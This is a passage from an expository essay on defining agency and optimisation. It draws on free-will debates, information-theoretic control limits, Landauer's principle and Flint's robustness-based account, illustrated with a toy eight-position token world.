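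Altair hopes to replace probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something. A system would then be objectively optimised when the complexity of its state falls. For example, Altair says that an ice cube is less complex than the same amount of liquid water. This is true of typical water, but in a deterministic world one can describe the exact state of a melted ice cube by giving the cube's earlier state, the laws and the time elapsed. That description is hardly longer than a description of the cube. A narrow target can also be complex. A machine that sets a thousand blank tiles to a prescribed, random-looking pattern hits a tiny target while making the tiles more complex. Altair was still working on the mathematics at the time.

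Another reader took the opposite view from Baker, arguing that we need a counterfactual prior, and that anyone who tries to do without one will end up using an equivalent while pretending it is objective. This seems right, but it need not make steering subjective. Our interests decide which comparison to make, but once we have chosen it, the answer does not depend on us. A train's speed is still objective even though it depends on what we measure it against. Similarly, when the starts are spread evenly along the track, it is a fact about the device that it raises the share of tokens on position 3 from one in eight to all of them.

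### A definition that requires open actions

Some definitions of agency demand that the action be open. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, let *S* be an agent's internal state, meaning the information it uses to act, *A* its action, and *S*′ the next state after the environment responds. A system exhibits agency if it meets three conditions:

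- Choice: H(*A*|*S*) > 0
- Effect: MI(*A*; *S*′|*S*) > 0
- Predictive asymmetry: ΔH ≠ 0, where ΔH = H(*S*′|*S*, *A*) − H(*S*, *A*|*S*′)

H(*A*|*S*) is the average entropy of the action *A* once we know *S*. The mutual information MI(*A*; *S*′|*S*) is the number of bits by which also learning *A* reduces our uncertainty about what comes next, *S*′.

Now let *S* be the complete state of a deterministic world. The action is an event in that world, so *S* fixes it. Given any state, one action has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. The entropy of this distribution is zero for every state, so the average entropy, H(*A*|*S*), is also zero. The effect condition fails as well, because MI(*A*; *S*′|*S*) cannot exceed H(*A*|*S*). So no action in a deterministic world satisfies either condition, whatever performs it.

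The device does, however, pass the predictive asymmetry condition without having any choice, as the definition uses the term. The formula for ΔH simplifies to H(*S*′) − H(*S*) − H(*A*|*S*), which is 0 − 3 − 0, or −3 bits, over four ticks with the device on and a random start. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also passes without having any choice.

The simplified formula also casts doubt on the experimental evidence for the condition. Hafez and colleagues simulated a double pendulum, a chaotic but deterministic system, in two batches of 300 runs and found ΔH close to zero. ΔH averaged −0.56 for trained controllers of a simulated running robot. They present this as the difference between physics and agency. But the formula gives zero for any system that has no action variable and whose successive states are equally spread out. If we add an action variable and the states remain equally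 spread out, ΔH equals −H(*A*|*S*), which is the choice condition again. The contrast may show little more than that only the robot had an action variable.

The derivation shows how much the definition given by Hafez and colleagues depends on what *S* includes. It does not refute the definition, because they do not intend *S* to be the complete state of the world. In the eight-position world, the device's action depends on which side of 3 the token is on. If *S* includes this, H(*A*|*S*) is zero. If *S* records only whether the token has arrived, H(*A*|*S*) is about 0.86 bits on the first tick, because a token that has not arrived moves right from three of the positions and left from four. The effect condition then also holds, though only narrowly, because one in three tokens moving right arrives on that tick, compared with one in four moving left.

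If *S* literally includes all the information the agent uses to act, any system that follows a fixed rule fails the choice condition. A chess program that always played the best move it could find would not be an agent, but it could become one by occasionally moving at random. On this reading, the condition measures unpredictability, which is not what most people mean by choice.

### Options as part of choosing

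Another response is to ask what we mean when we say that someone could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* observes that when we deliberate, we assume there is more than one action we are able to perform. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and some try to show that this assumption can also be true there.

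In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains "could" using simple planning programs. Such a program starts with an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. It labels every state that is one action away from the initial state as reachable, then every state one action away from those, and so on until it labels the goal. If a driver in San Jose knows how to get to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, both cities are reachable. Yudkowsky proposes that the feeling that we could do something is what this label feels like in our own planning. "I could jump off the cliff" means that if I chose to jump, I would end up at the bottom. This can be true even if it is physically impossible that I will choose to jump.

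The program has to assume each action and work out what would follow before it can select one. All but one of these assumptions are false, but the program cannot determine which one is true until it has finished. So evaluating the alternatives is part of what produces the action, although only one of them happens. Yudkowsky concludes that possibility is in the mind. If there are three apples on a table, no arrangement of particles corresponds to the claim that there could have been four.

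Gary Drescher takes a similar view in his book *Good and Real*. His 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, illustrates it with a virtual world whose program determines everything that happens. A creature in this world has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It works out what would happen if it moved each way, and it moves towards the fruit. The outcome was certain from the start, but Drescher says this does not mean the creature made no choice, just as a computer really does add up a list of numbers even though the sum was certain. A creature that did nothing in particular because it reasoned that nothing can change would do worse.

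Drescher acknowledges that his account relies on a relation of what would be the case if an action were taken, and that he has no formal theory of this relation. He also accepts a surprising consequence. He concludes that he has a choice about whether the universe, a billion years ago, was in a state that would lead to his right hand being raised now, although he can neither cause nor change that fact. The universe was in such a state if he raises his hand, and not otherwise. An intervention that broke the laws of nature at his arm and left the past unchanged would give a different answer. So people who agree that determined systems make choices have still not settled which comparison those choices involve.

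These accounts work for planners. When a system evaluates several options, an observer can use those options as the list of alternatives instead of inventing one, and compare the chosen option with a random one from the list. The device in the eight-position world has a sensor, a motor and a rule, but it evaluates no options, so on Yudkowsky's account there is nothing it could have done instead. If steering required such options, neither the device nor natural selection would steer.

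### What an agent cannot know about its own choice

Ismael gives a different reason why the future is open to an agent. A computer with complete physical information still cannot truthfully answer the question "Is the answer about to appear on this screen 'no'?" Another computer could answer it, but this one changes the fact by answering. Similarly, suppose you have to predict whether a simple switch will go up or down, but you must enter your prediction first and the switch then does the opposite. More information would not help you predict correctly.

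People are in a similar position with their own decisions. Any prediction of what I will do depends on predicting what I will decide, and I can overturn that prediction up to the last moment. If my partner tells me what I am about to do, I may do the opposite out of annoyance. Once I have decided, evidence about what I was going to decide no longer matters. Ismael therefore rejects the idea that we are merely ignorant of a future that is already there for us to know. Our decisions affect the future because actions leave records only in that direction. Ismael, like the physicist Carlo Rovelli, attributes this to the growth of entropy.

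This openness exists from the agent's own point of view. Ismael accepts that from a detached perspective "what will be will be", and an observer who kept any predictions private could in principle know what I will do. For that observer, my reaching the goal still has probability 0 or 1. Ismael adds that, because nothing travels faster than light, influences can arrive tomorrow from places that nobody here could know about today. Even if we knew every event that could have affected us so far, the laws would still allow many futures. So nobody inside a universe like ours can ever know the complete state that makes every probability 0 or 1, even though that state exists.

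### Possibilities at a coarser level

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, looks for alternative futures in the coarse description of a system. At the finest level, an event is possible if it can follow from the system's exact state. At the level of beliefs, goals and actions, it is possible if it can follow from the coarse state, which many exact states share. A system can therefore be deterministic at one level and not at the other.

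In the eight-position world, suppose we describe the token only as left of 3, on 3 or right of 3. If it is on the right and the device is on, then one tick later it will be on 3 if it started at 4, or still on the right if it started at 5, 6 or 7. The coarse state therefore allows two futures, although the exact rule allows only one from each position. If we also assigned a probability to each exact position, we would get a baseline with values between 0 and 1.

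A token to the right of 3 does not have free will in List's account, because free will also requires that a system act on something like beliefs and desires, and that these make the difference to what it does. He argues that the best explanation of such a system treats it as choosing among options, as when a political scientist explains a vote by supposing that the voter could have picked another party. He concludes that the alternatives are real because our best explanation needs them.

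This is a reasonable defence of ordinary talk about choice, and it allows for systems whose behaviour is easy to predict. But it does not help us define an agent by its steering, because we have to recognise the agent, by explaining it in terms of beliefs and goals, before we can say which of the coarse possibilities were its options.

### Steward's objection

The philosopher Helen Steward thinks none of this is enough. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* (2012), she argues that determinism rules out action itself, including the actions of animals. Most people who think determinism rules out freedom are worried about moral responsibility instead.

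According to Steward (2014), in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, an agent is supposed to be a source of what happens in a stronger sense than an ordinary cause. A brick that breaks a window causes the damage, but something else caused the brick to break it. When a bird flaps off in one direction, it settles whether it will go that way, and it cannot settle this if the state of the world long before it hatched had already done so. Steward finds it "quite literally incredible" that initial conditions and laws fix every such movement.

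In Steward's view, an agent with overwhelming reasons to do one thing need not be able to do the opposite, as long as this particular action might not have occurred. It may even be inevitable that the agent will do something of the kind before long. Steward does not think that random events among particles would solve the problem, because if an animal's parts fixed everything the whole animal did, the animal would settle nothing, whether or not its parts behaved deterministically. She believes that the whole must be able to affect its parts, and admits that her account of how it could is far from the last word.

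Steward has a strong point against accounts that tie agency to deliberation. People jiggle their feet, wander up and down a room and do many other things out of habit, without evaluating any options, and animals presumably do this even more. Yudkowsky and Drescher explain what it is to choose, which leaves out much of what we ordinarily call acting. Steward's requirement is also a problem for List, since the exact state of the world still settles which of the coarse possibilities comes about.

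The weak step in the argument is from "the agent settles it" to "nothing settled it beforehand". A compatibilist can say that the bird settles where it goes because the outcome depends on what the bird does, even if earlier events determined what the bird would do. Steward rejects a weak version of this reply, but *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling* argues that compatibilists have a better one. Neither side can point to an observation that would decide the matter, since they agree on what birds do and disagree about what makes a bird the source of its actions.

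Even if Steward is right, an open future would not provide the missing baseline. Suppose the device works partly by chance and brings the token to 3 nine times out of ten. If we use the device's own chances as the baseline, an arrival at 3 scores only about 0.15 bits, and the score falls as we make the device more reliable. Determinism is the limiting case, in which the device never fails and the score is zero. To find the steering, we would still have to compare the device with something else.

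## What reversible physics allows a steering system to do

While the device in the eight-position world is on, a token on 2, 3 or 4 will be on 3 one tick later. The present state of this world fixes its future but not its past, because a token on 3 could have come from any of those positions. As far as physicists know, the fundamental laws of nature do not work like this. In classical mechanics, the complete state of an isolated system determines its earlier states as well as its later ones, and so does the complete state of a quantum system that nobody measures. Such laws are called reversible, and they never take two different exact states to the same state, because that state would then have two possible pasts.

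Reversible physics is a problem for the idea that an agent pushes the world into a small set of states. If an isolated system has eight possible exact starting states, it also has eight possible end states, whatever it contains and however long it runs.

We cannot count states that vary continuously, but we can measure the volume they take up in a state space with one axis for each position and each momentum. According to Liouville's theorem, a region of this space keeps its volume as the states in it evolve. For a particle on a line, with position *q*, momentum *p* and energy *H*, the laws of motion are

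d*q*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*q*

The volume of a small region of states grows at the rate ∂²*H*/∂*q*∂*p* − ∂²*H*/∂*p*∂*q*, which is always zero, so the region can change shape but its volume stays the same.

A ball rolling into a valley obeys this rule, even though different starting points lead to the same resting place. Suppose first that there is no friction and that the pull towards the bottom is proportional to the distance from it. A ball released from rest then takes the same time to reach the bottom wherever it starts, but one that starts twice as far away arrives moving twice as fast. The differences in position have become differences in speed, and the ball rolls on up the other side. With friction, it eventually stops because its energy passes into small motions of the molecules in the ground and the air. The exact state of those molecules still determines where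 the ball started, although nobody could work it out.

So states can converge in some variables, or under a coarse description, but the exact states of the whole universe cannot converge. A target set must therefore be at least as large in volume as the set of starting states from which the system reaches it. The target "the car is at the airport" is small only in the variables we choose to list. It includes an enormous number of exact states of the car, the exhaust gas and the warm road behind it.

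### Where the lost distinctions go

We can make the eight-position world reversible by giving the device a record, which is either blank or holds a number from 0 to 7. For simplicity, let the device do all its work in one tick:

(*x*, blank) becomes (3, *x*)

The eight possible starts now lead to eight different final states. The token's entropy falls from 3 bits to 0, the record's rises from 0 to 3, and the total stays at 3 bits. An observer who looked only at the token would see all eight starts converge on one state.

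A complete rule also has to specify what happens when the record is not blank. The simplest choice is to swap each (*x*, blank) with (3, *x*) and leave all other states unchanged. But then a second tick takes (3, *x*) back to (*x*, blank), which undoes the correction. The device also fails if someone pushes the token off 3 after the record has been filled. For example, a token on 5 with 6 in the record stays on 5. To correct a series of disturbances, the device needs a fresh blank record for each one, because each correction uses one up.

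One could try to wipe the record and use it again. But that would take eight states, (3, 0) to (3, 7), to the single state (3, blank), which reversible laws forbid unless the distinctions pass into something else. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out what this costs if they pass into surroundings at temperature *T*. Erasing one bit must raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so it must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the cost of erasing our record is at least

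3 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K) × 300 K × ln 2 ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Lifting a one-gram token by a metre takes about a billion billion times as much energy, so this heat requirement will not limit any ordinary device. It also does not apply if we already know what the record contains. If we know it holds a 6, a procedure that turns 6 into blank takes one state to one state and need not release any heat. The requirement arises because a single procedure has to work for all eight possible records.

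There is some dispute about which step in the process must produce entropy. The argument usually concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that observes the molecules of a gas and uses what it learns to lower the gas's entropy, apparently violating the second law of thermodynamics. The usual answer, which Charles Bennett defends in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, is that the demon fills its memory with observations and must produce entropy when it erases them. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) argues that observing the molecules produces the entropy instead. Whichever is right, reversibility alone requires the 3 bits from the token to end up somewhere.

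### What a controller gains by sensing

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compare a controller that uses feedback to Maxwell's demon, and they prove a limit on how much it can achieve. Let *X* be the state of the system before the controller acts, *X*′ the state afterwards and *C* the state of the controller. The controller removes H(*X*) − H(*X*′) bits of entropy. Under open-loop control it acts without sensing the system, so *C* is independent of *X*. Under closed-loop control it has I(*X*; *C*) bits of information about the system, where

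I(*X*; *C*) = H(*X*) + H(*C*) − H(*X*, *C*)

If ΔH_open is the most entropy that the controller could remove without sensing, the limit is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(*X*; *C*)

Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

The original proof includes enough of the surroundings to make the whole system closed, then uses the fact that its total entropy cannot change. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives a shorter proof. After sensing, a controller is equivalent to an open-loop controller that faces a smaller range of possible states. On average these states have entropy H(*X*|*C*), and the controller can remove at most ΔH_open of it, leaving at least H(*X*|*C*) − ΔH_open. Subtracting this from H(*X*) gives the limit, because H(*X*) − H(*X*|*C*) = I(*X*; *C*).

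Suppose we join the ends of the track to make a ring, so that 0 follows 7, and the controller can only shift the token around the ring by some number of places. A shift never sends two positions to the same place. If the token is equally likely to be at any position, the results are as follows.

| What the controller senses | Information | What it does | Possible final positions | Entropy removed |
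|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | Makes any shift | 0 to 7 | 0 bits |
| Which half the token is in | 1 bit | Shifts 4–7 onto 0–3 | 0 to 3 | 1 bit |
| Which pair of neighbours it is in | 2 bits | Shifts that pair onto 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 bits |
| Its exact position | 3 bits | Shifts it to 3 | 3 only | 3 bits |

With full sensing, this controller does the same job as the device with a record, in two steps. It copies the position, taking (*x*, blank) to (*x*, *x*), and then shifts the token, taking (*x*, *x*) to (3, *x*). After the copy, the controller holds the token's position but the token hasn't moved, so anyone who has not seen the copy is still 3 bits uncertain about where it is. The shift narrows the outcome for everyone, because it moves the token to 3 from any starting position.

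If the original device's mechanism was a tilted track, it needed no information in this sense, because the track brings every token to 3 without sensing anything. ΔH_open is then already 3 bits. But the track merges different starting positions, so in a reversible world the differences between them have to pass into the surroundings as heat. A system can narrow outcomes by using information or by having somewhere to release entropy, and the limit allows for both.

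A controller may also fail to use all of its information. Touchette and Lloyd consider one that reads a position with some random error and then moves the system back by the amount it read. If the position and the error follow bell curves of equal width, the reading carries half a bit of information about the position. But the controller removes no uncertainty, because it replaces the original spread with an equally large error. If it moves the system back by half the reading instead, it removes the full half bit.

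In an unstable system, a controller needs information just to keep the range of possible states from growing. If every available action doubles that range at each tick, ΔH_open is −1 bit, and the controller has to gather at least one bit per tick to keep the range constant.

The longer paper defines ΔH_open as the largest reduction achievable without sensing from any initial distribution, not only the actual one. Suppose one button moves a token on 0–3 to position 3 and leaves a token elsewhere alone, while a second button moves a token on 4–7 to position 3 and leaves a token elsewhere alone. If the token is equally likely to be on any of the eight positions, the better choice without sensing is the second button, which removes about 1.5 bits. Knowing which half the token is in provides one bit and lets the controller press the right button, which removes all 3 bits. This is more than the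 sum of 1.5 bits and the one bit from sensing, but it is within the limit, because ΔH_open is larger than 1.5 bits. If the token were equally likely to be on 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7, the second button would remove log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so the limit with one bit of sensing is about 3.3 bits.

The limit also concerns only how narrow the range of outcomes is. A controller that always brought the token to 7 would remove the same 3 bits as one that always brought it to 3. Touchette and Lloyd regard reducing entropy as a prerequisite for control, but accept that control requires more.

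### How one observed bit can unlock many

johnswentworth once conjectured that observing one more bit could add at most one bit of optimisation, and then found that this was false. His counterexample is a channel that transmits a message of a million bits, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one who has seen the password gets all million bits through. A smaller version needs only one secret bit. If a message of 1,001 bits gets through only when its last digit matches the secret bit, a sender who knows the bit can convey 1,000 bits at a time. One who does not can convey only about 500 on average.

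This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because the two results measure different things. In johnswentworth's question, somebody gives the system a random goal, and the bits of optimisation are the most that an observer could learn about the goal from the outcome. They measure how many different outcomes the system can bring about on demand. Touchette and Lloyd measure how much a controller reduces the uncertainty about one system's state. If a sender has a fixed message to deliver and the output is blank unless the password is right, knowing the password changes the output from almost certainly blank to certainly the message, which removes hardly any entropy. The million bits come from the range of messages the sender might have wanted to deliver.

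The case is harder if the output tape starts out full of random digits, because writing the message then does remove a million bits of entropy. The controller has only 50 bits of information about the password, and a controller that had to guess would remove almost nothing. Yet the limit still holds, for the same reason as in the two-button case. One of the possible initial distributions makes the password certain to match the controller's guess. With that distribution, the controller would remove a million bits without sensing, so ΔH_open is already a million bits.

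A few bits of knowledge, such as the password, can have enormous effects, but they do not create the blank space that those effects require. The password unlocks a mechanism that somebody has already built, and that mechanism produces most of the effect. In a reversible world, the mechanism must also store the old contents of the tape somewhere. It could swap them with the message, for example, which would leave a million random digits in the sender's memory.

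### Agency as a failure of closure

Physics gives another way to describe the openness that agents seem to have. Rovelli (2020) argues in *Agency in Physics* that calling something an agent means ignoring some of the physical links that explain what it does. For example, we can explain how compression heats a gas without asking whether a person pushed a piston or wind drove air down a mountainside. In both cases, the explanation starts with the compression. A meteorite is an agent in this wide sense for someone studying the surface of the Moon.

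Rovelli is mainly interested in a narrower class that he calls independent agents, whose inner workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. His example is a person deciding whether to open a door. Suppose we describe the world by macroscopic variables, such as the positions of the door and the person. Most of the time we can predict the later values of these variables fairly well from their earlier ones, so the description is approximately closed. Rovelli identifies agency with the breakdown of this approximation, which happens while the person is deciding. The same macroscopic past is then compatible with several macroscopic futures, and which one happens depends on microscopic details that the description leaves out.

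As in List's account, the exact laws can still be deterministic, but Rovelli also asks why the future, rather than the past, is open. Nothing in a collision between two billiard balls picks out a direction of time. The collision makes a difference to the future if we hold the past fixed, and to the past if we hold the future fixed. We describe it as affecting the future because the future is what we ourselves can affect. Our own agency therefore needs a different explanation, and Rovelli explains it by the growth of entropy, which he traces to the low entropy of the early universe.

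His model consists of a hot body, the agent, and a colder world made of *N* similar parts. Every so often the hot body touches one of the parts at random and passes it some heat, *Q*. That part stays warmer than the others until the heat spreads. The contact takes the world from one macroscopic state to one of *N* possible states, which produces log₂ *N* bits of information. If the agent is at temperature *T*ₐ and the world at *T*_w, entropy rises by *Q*/*T*_w − *Q*/*T*ₐ. Rovelli argues that this rise must be at least *k* ln 2 for each bit produced. A choice among eight parts therefore requires a rise of at least 3*k* ln 2, the same as for erasing the token's record. With the agent at 310 K and the world at 300 K, *Q* would have to be at least 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. As the temperatures get closer, the required heat grows without limit, and at equal temperatures no choice is possible.

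Rovelli bases this requirement on the premise that information has to come from somewhere and that growing entropy is the only available source, rather than deriving it from the motion of the parts. The model also leaves out steering. Rovelli's agent takes a world in one macroscopic state and leaves it in any of *N*, whereas the device in the eight-position world takes a token that might be in any of eight positions and leaves it in one. The hot body has no target, and the model would be the same if the heat went to a different part. A chess computer does pursue a target, but it belongs to another of Rovelli's categories because its rules determine its move and a macroscopic description that includes those rules stays closed. On his account, choosing a move this way produces no entropy.

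But his explanation of the direction of time does carry over to steering. If we run the reversible eight-position world backwards, tokens leave position 3 for scattered positions while their records go blank. The same law governs both directions, but the process looks like steering in only one because we assume the records started blank. Blank records have low entropy, and they play the same role in this small world as the low entropy of the early universe does in ours. Rovelli makes a similar comparison, describing a memory as a trace that the world leaves on a system and an action as a trace that a system leaves on the world. Both need low entropy at the start.

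### Modelling as the mark of an agent

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that Rovelli's notion covers every interacting physical system, so "agency" adds nothing to "interaction". The objection is fair against his wide sense of agency, but less so against his independent agents. They propose defining an agent as a system that processes information by modelling its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. The model need only sort what the system receives into categories. More complex agents have feedback between their models, consult stored patterns, or simulate situations they have never met. An agent must have internal structure to do any of this, so a particle with no parts or internal variables cannot be one.

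The proposal distinguishes between systems that a test based on narrowing outcomes would treat alike. A device with a sensor qualifies because it sorts positions into left of 3, on 3 and right of 3 and uses the result to choose a direction. A tilted track doesn't qualify because it has no internal model, and neither does a device that plays back a fixed list of steps. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the proposal roughly requires a system to have information about its surroundings that affects what it does next.

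But the threshold is very low. Barzegar and colleagues allow that a single electron could in principle be an agent if it categorised its surroundings using its position and spin, though they admit this is counterintuitive. They also make agency depend on the level of description. An atom might count if we treat it as a composite but not as a single unit, and both an ant and its anthill can be agents. The definition also doesn't require the system to bring about any particular result. A device that sensed the token's position and used it to scatter tokens more widely would qualify, and so would one that brought them to 3.

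### Steering that does not last

Reversibility also limits how long a steered outcome can last. According to Poincaré's recurrence theorem, if a system's state space has finite volume and its laws preserve volume, almost every state returns arbitrarily close to where it began, and does so infinitely often. If we follow a small region of states from tick to tick, its successive images all have the same volume, so they cannot all stay separate in a finite space, and two of them must overlap. If we run both back until the earlier one coincides with the original region, the later one still overlaps it, so some states that started in the region have returned to it.

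In the reversible eight-position world with the swapping rule, returning to the starting state takes two ticks. Larger systems can take far longer. A world described by 100 bits has about 10³⁰ states. If it passed through all of them in a single cycle, at a billion states per second, it would need about 40 trillion years to return, or roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The recurrence theorem may not apply to the real universe, whose state space may not have a finite volume.

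Some systems are also ergodic, which means that over a long enough time, a typical trajectory spends time in each region in proportion to the region's volume. If the 100-bit world included our token and went through every state, the token would be on position 3 for exactly one-eighth of the cycle, however well the device worked. *Defining optimization* concludes that in some sense no optimisation is possible in an ergodic system, because every trajectory eventually spreads out. Yet physical laws are often ergodic, and we constantly see things that look like optimisation. The page suggests that optimisation can be a temporary property of a trajectory.

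This seems right, and it means a claim about steering must specify a period of time. A controller that holds the token on 3 for a century has narrowed where the token will be during that century, even if the token spends most of the next trillion years elsewhere. Touchette and Lloyd's simulation of a chaotic system shows the same thing on a much shorter scale. Without control, the system's value jumps irregularly between 0 and 1. When they switched on a feedback controller at step 50, the value settled near 0.74 and stayed there until they switched the controller off at step 150, when the jumps began again.

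## Convergence to a target despite disturbance

Optimisation power measures how improbable an outcome was. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint asks instead whether the system would still have reached that outcome if something had disturbed it on the way. An optimizing system, in his sense, meets three conditions:

1. It tends to move into a small set of configurations, the target set.
2. It does this from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction.
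3. If something perturbs it on the way, it keeps moving towards the same target set.

In the eight-position world, the basin consists of the eight states in which the device is on, and the target is the one with the token on 3. Wherever we move the token, the device returns it to 3. A token that happens to sit on 3 with the device off also scores 3 bits of optimisation power, but if we push it to 5, it stays there. A device that only brought tokens into the range from 2 to 5 would score just 1 bit, but it would bring them back into that range after every push.

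This question has an answer even in a deterministic world. A push puts the system into a different state, and the same rule determines what happens from there. We don't have to suppose that the token could have gone somewhere else from where it was, or imagine the world without the device. But we still have to choose the sets and decide how to compare their sizes. If we count states, the basin is eight times as large as the target, so the old score, with the basin as the baseline, is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

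In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in agent foundations, argues that the third condition is redundant, because the second condition guarantees that the system will reach the target after any perturbation that leaves it inside its basin. She is right, but a basin can be fairly large and still offer no protection against perturbations. The device that plays back a fixed list of three steps to the left has such a basin. Its state includes the number of steps remaining, and four states lead to position 3: the token on 6 with three steps remaining, on 5 with two, on 4 with one, and on 3 with none. The basin is four times the size of the target, but any push to the token takes the system out of it. The third condition is useful because it requires the basin to surround the system's path, at least in some directions.

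### Overwriting a running program

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which means repeatedly moving a guess downhill on some function. Here the function is (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is √2. Its slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and each step subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the current estimate:

*x* → *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

If the estimate starts at 1, the slope is −4, so the first step raises it to 1.004. After more than a thousand steps it settles at about 1.41421356. Suppose somebody pauses the program halfway and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, so the next step lowers the estimate to 2.916, and the program still converges to the same answer. Very little software can recover from a change like this. If we changed a variable in a web server while it was answering a request, the server would probably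 crash or send the wrong page.

Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can represent, which is too broad. If we overwrite the estimate with 0, the slope is zero and the program stops there. If we use −1, it settles on −1.41421356, the negative square root of two instead of the positive one we wanted. If we use 100, the next step overshoots to about −3,900, the one after that to over 200 million, and the program soon crashes because the number is too large to store. The program still reaches the positive root from anything between slightly above 0 and about 15.8.

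The estimate is also only a small part of the system, which Flint takes to be the whole physical computer so that we don't mistake a passive part for the thing that does the optimising. The target set then contains every arrangement of the computer's atoms in which the right memory cells hold √2. Most changes to the program's code would take the computer out of the basin of attraction.

A building site has the same structure. Flint imagines a sealed chamber that contains builders, food, beds, materials, a blueprint and a reason to follow it. If we remove some walls overnight, the builders put them back the next day, but scrambling the chamber's atoms thoroughly enough would leave no builders to finish the house. A tree is even harder to stop, because it may sprout a new trunk after being cut down at the base. Losing a branch changes the tree's final shape, but Flint includes every full-grown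 shape in the target set.

Flint says that a billiard table and a satellite are not optimizing systems. If we move one ball while the others are in motion, they all come to rest in different places, and Flint concludes that the table is not robust to any kind of perturbation. This is true of the balls' positions but not of their speeds. Friction stops the balls however we disturb them, so the table is an optimizing system if the target is that no ball is moving. If a tree's target can include any full-grown shape, it is hard to see why the table's target can't include any arrangement of balls at rest.

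A satellite given a small nudge stays in its new orbit instead of returning to the old one, so Flint doesn't count it as an optimizing system. Yet he later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop of target states. He was right to exclude an ideal satellite, but drag from the thin air gradually lowers a real one in a low orbit, and it will come down from almost any such orbit. If it has thrusters that restore its height, the drag becomes a disturbance that the system overcomes. Drag can therefore drive one optimizing system and disturb another, depending on the target we choose.

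### A ball in a valley, with and without a robot

*The ground of optimization* compares optimizing systems on three scales: robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is how many ways, and how far, we can perturb a system without changing where it ends up. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom if we change its position or speed, but not if we turn it into a cube or build a barrier across the slope. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier, so the system withstands more kinds of disturbance. Flint sees the difference between the two cases as a gradual increase in robustness, with no sharp line between them.

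The robot also makes the system more fragile in other ways. Cutting a wire or flipping a single bit in its memory may disable it or make it work against its task, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. We therefore can't always say which of two systems is more robust overall. To do so, we would have to weigh barriers against flipped bits, perhaps by how often each occurs, and this would bring back the kind of probability distribution that the perturbation test seemed to avoid.

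Duality is the extent to which we can divide a system into a part that optimises and a part that it optimises. The robot and the ball divide easily, but according to Flint a tree does not. It is hard to single out the tree's DNA as the optimising part, because every cell has a copy, damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell.

Retargetability is the extent to which a microscopic change can give a system a new target that it pursues just as robustly. If we reverse one sign in the robot's code, it may move the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. We would have to reshape the valley to do the same for a ball without a robot. A tree is somewhere in between, since we would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once to change the shape of its leaves.

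Flint suggests that retargetability may point towards the idea of an agent. Retargetability distinguishes two versions of the device in the eight-position world that move the token identically. One has a motor, a sensor and a stored number, and changing the number from 3 to 5 gives it a new target. The other is a tilted track, which someone would have to rebuild to change its target. But a digital thermostat is also very easy to retarget, probably much easier than a person with a lifelong ambition, so being easier to retarget does not make something more of an agent.

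### Bottle caps and livers

Flint developed his definition partly in response to two counterexamples. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan considers definitions on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or acted randomly. These are versions of the removal and randomisation baselines.

His first example, which he credits largely to the researcher Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, or with a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. With the cap on, the water stays within a small set of states. The definitions therefore imply that the cap is optimising for water in the bottle, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

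Filan includes Yudkowsky's definition in this family but admits that the cap alone is not a counterexample to it. Yudkowsky calls something an optimiser only if that describes it better than a plain mechanical account does, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes a cap well. Filan is uneasy about this defence because he thinks a system that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that we can predict from its code, should still count as an optimiser.

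So his second example is his own liver, which has no such simple description. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. It therefore raises his bank balance about as well as it could, but it would be absurd to say it is optimising his bank balance. The liver breaks down toxins and makes proteins, and this affects his income as a side effect. This case does count against Yudkowsky's definition and simpler ones that rely on removal.

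One reader suggested describing both objects only as downstream of an optimiser, since real optimisers produced them. Filan replied that this would make the Earth's crust downstream of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap determined to stay on its bottle. It would succeed under a far wider range of conditions than an ordinary cap, including when people tried to remove it, which is close to Flint's idea of robustness.

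Flint replies that the bottle cap does not meet his definition because the system's basin is no larger than its target. Water that starts inside the bottle stays there, but a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. An open jar of silica gel in a sealed box would meet the definition, because it draws in water vapour from anywhere in the box, yet it seems no more of an agent than the cap.

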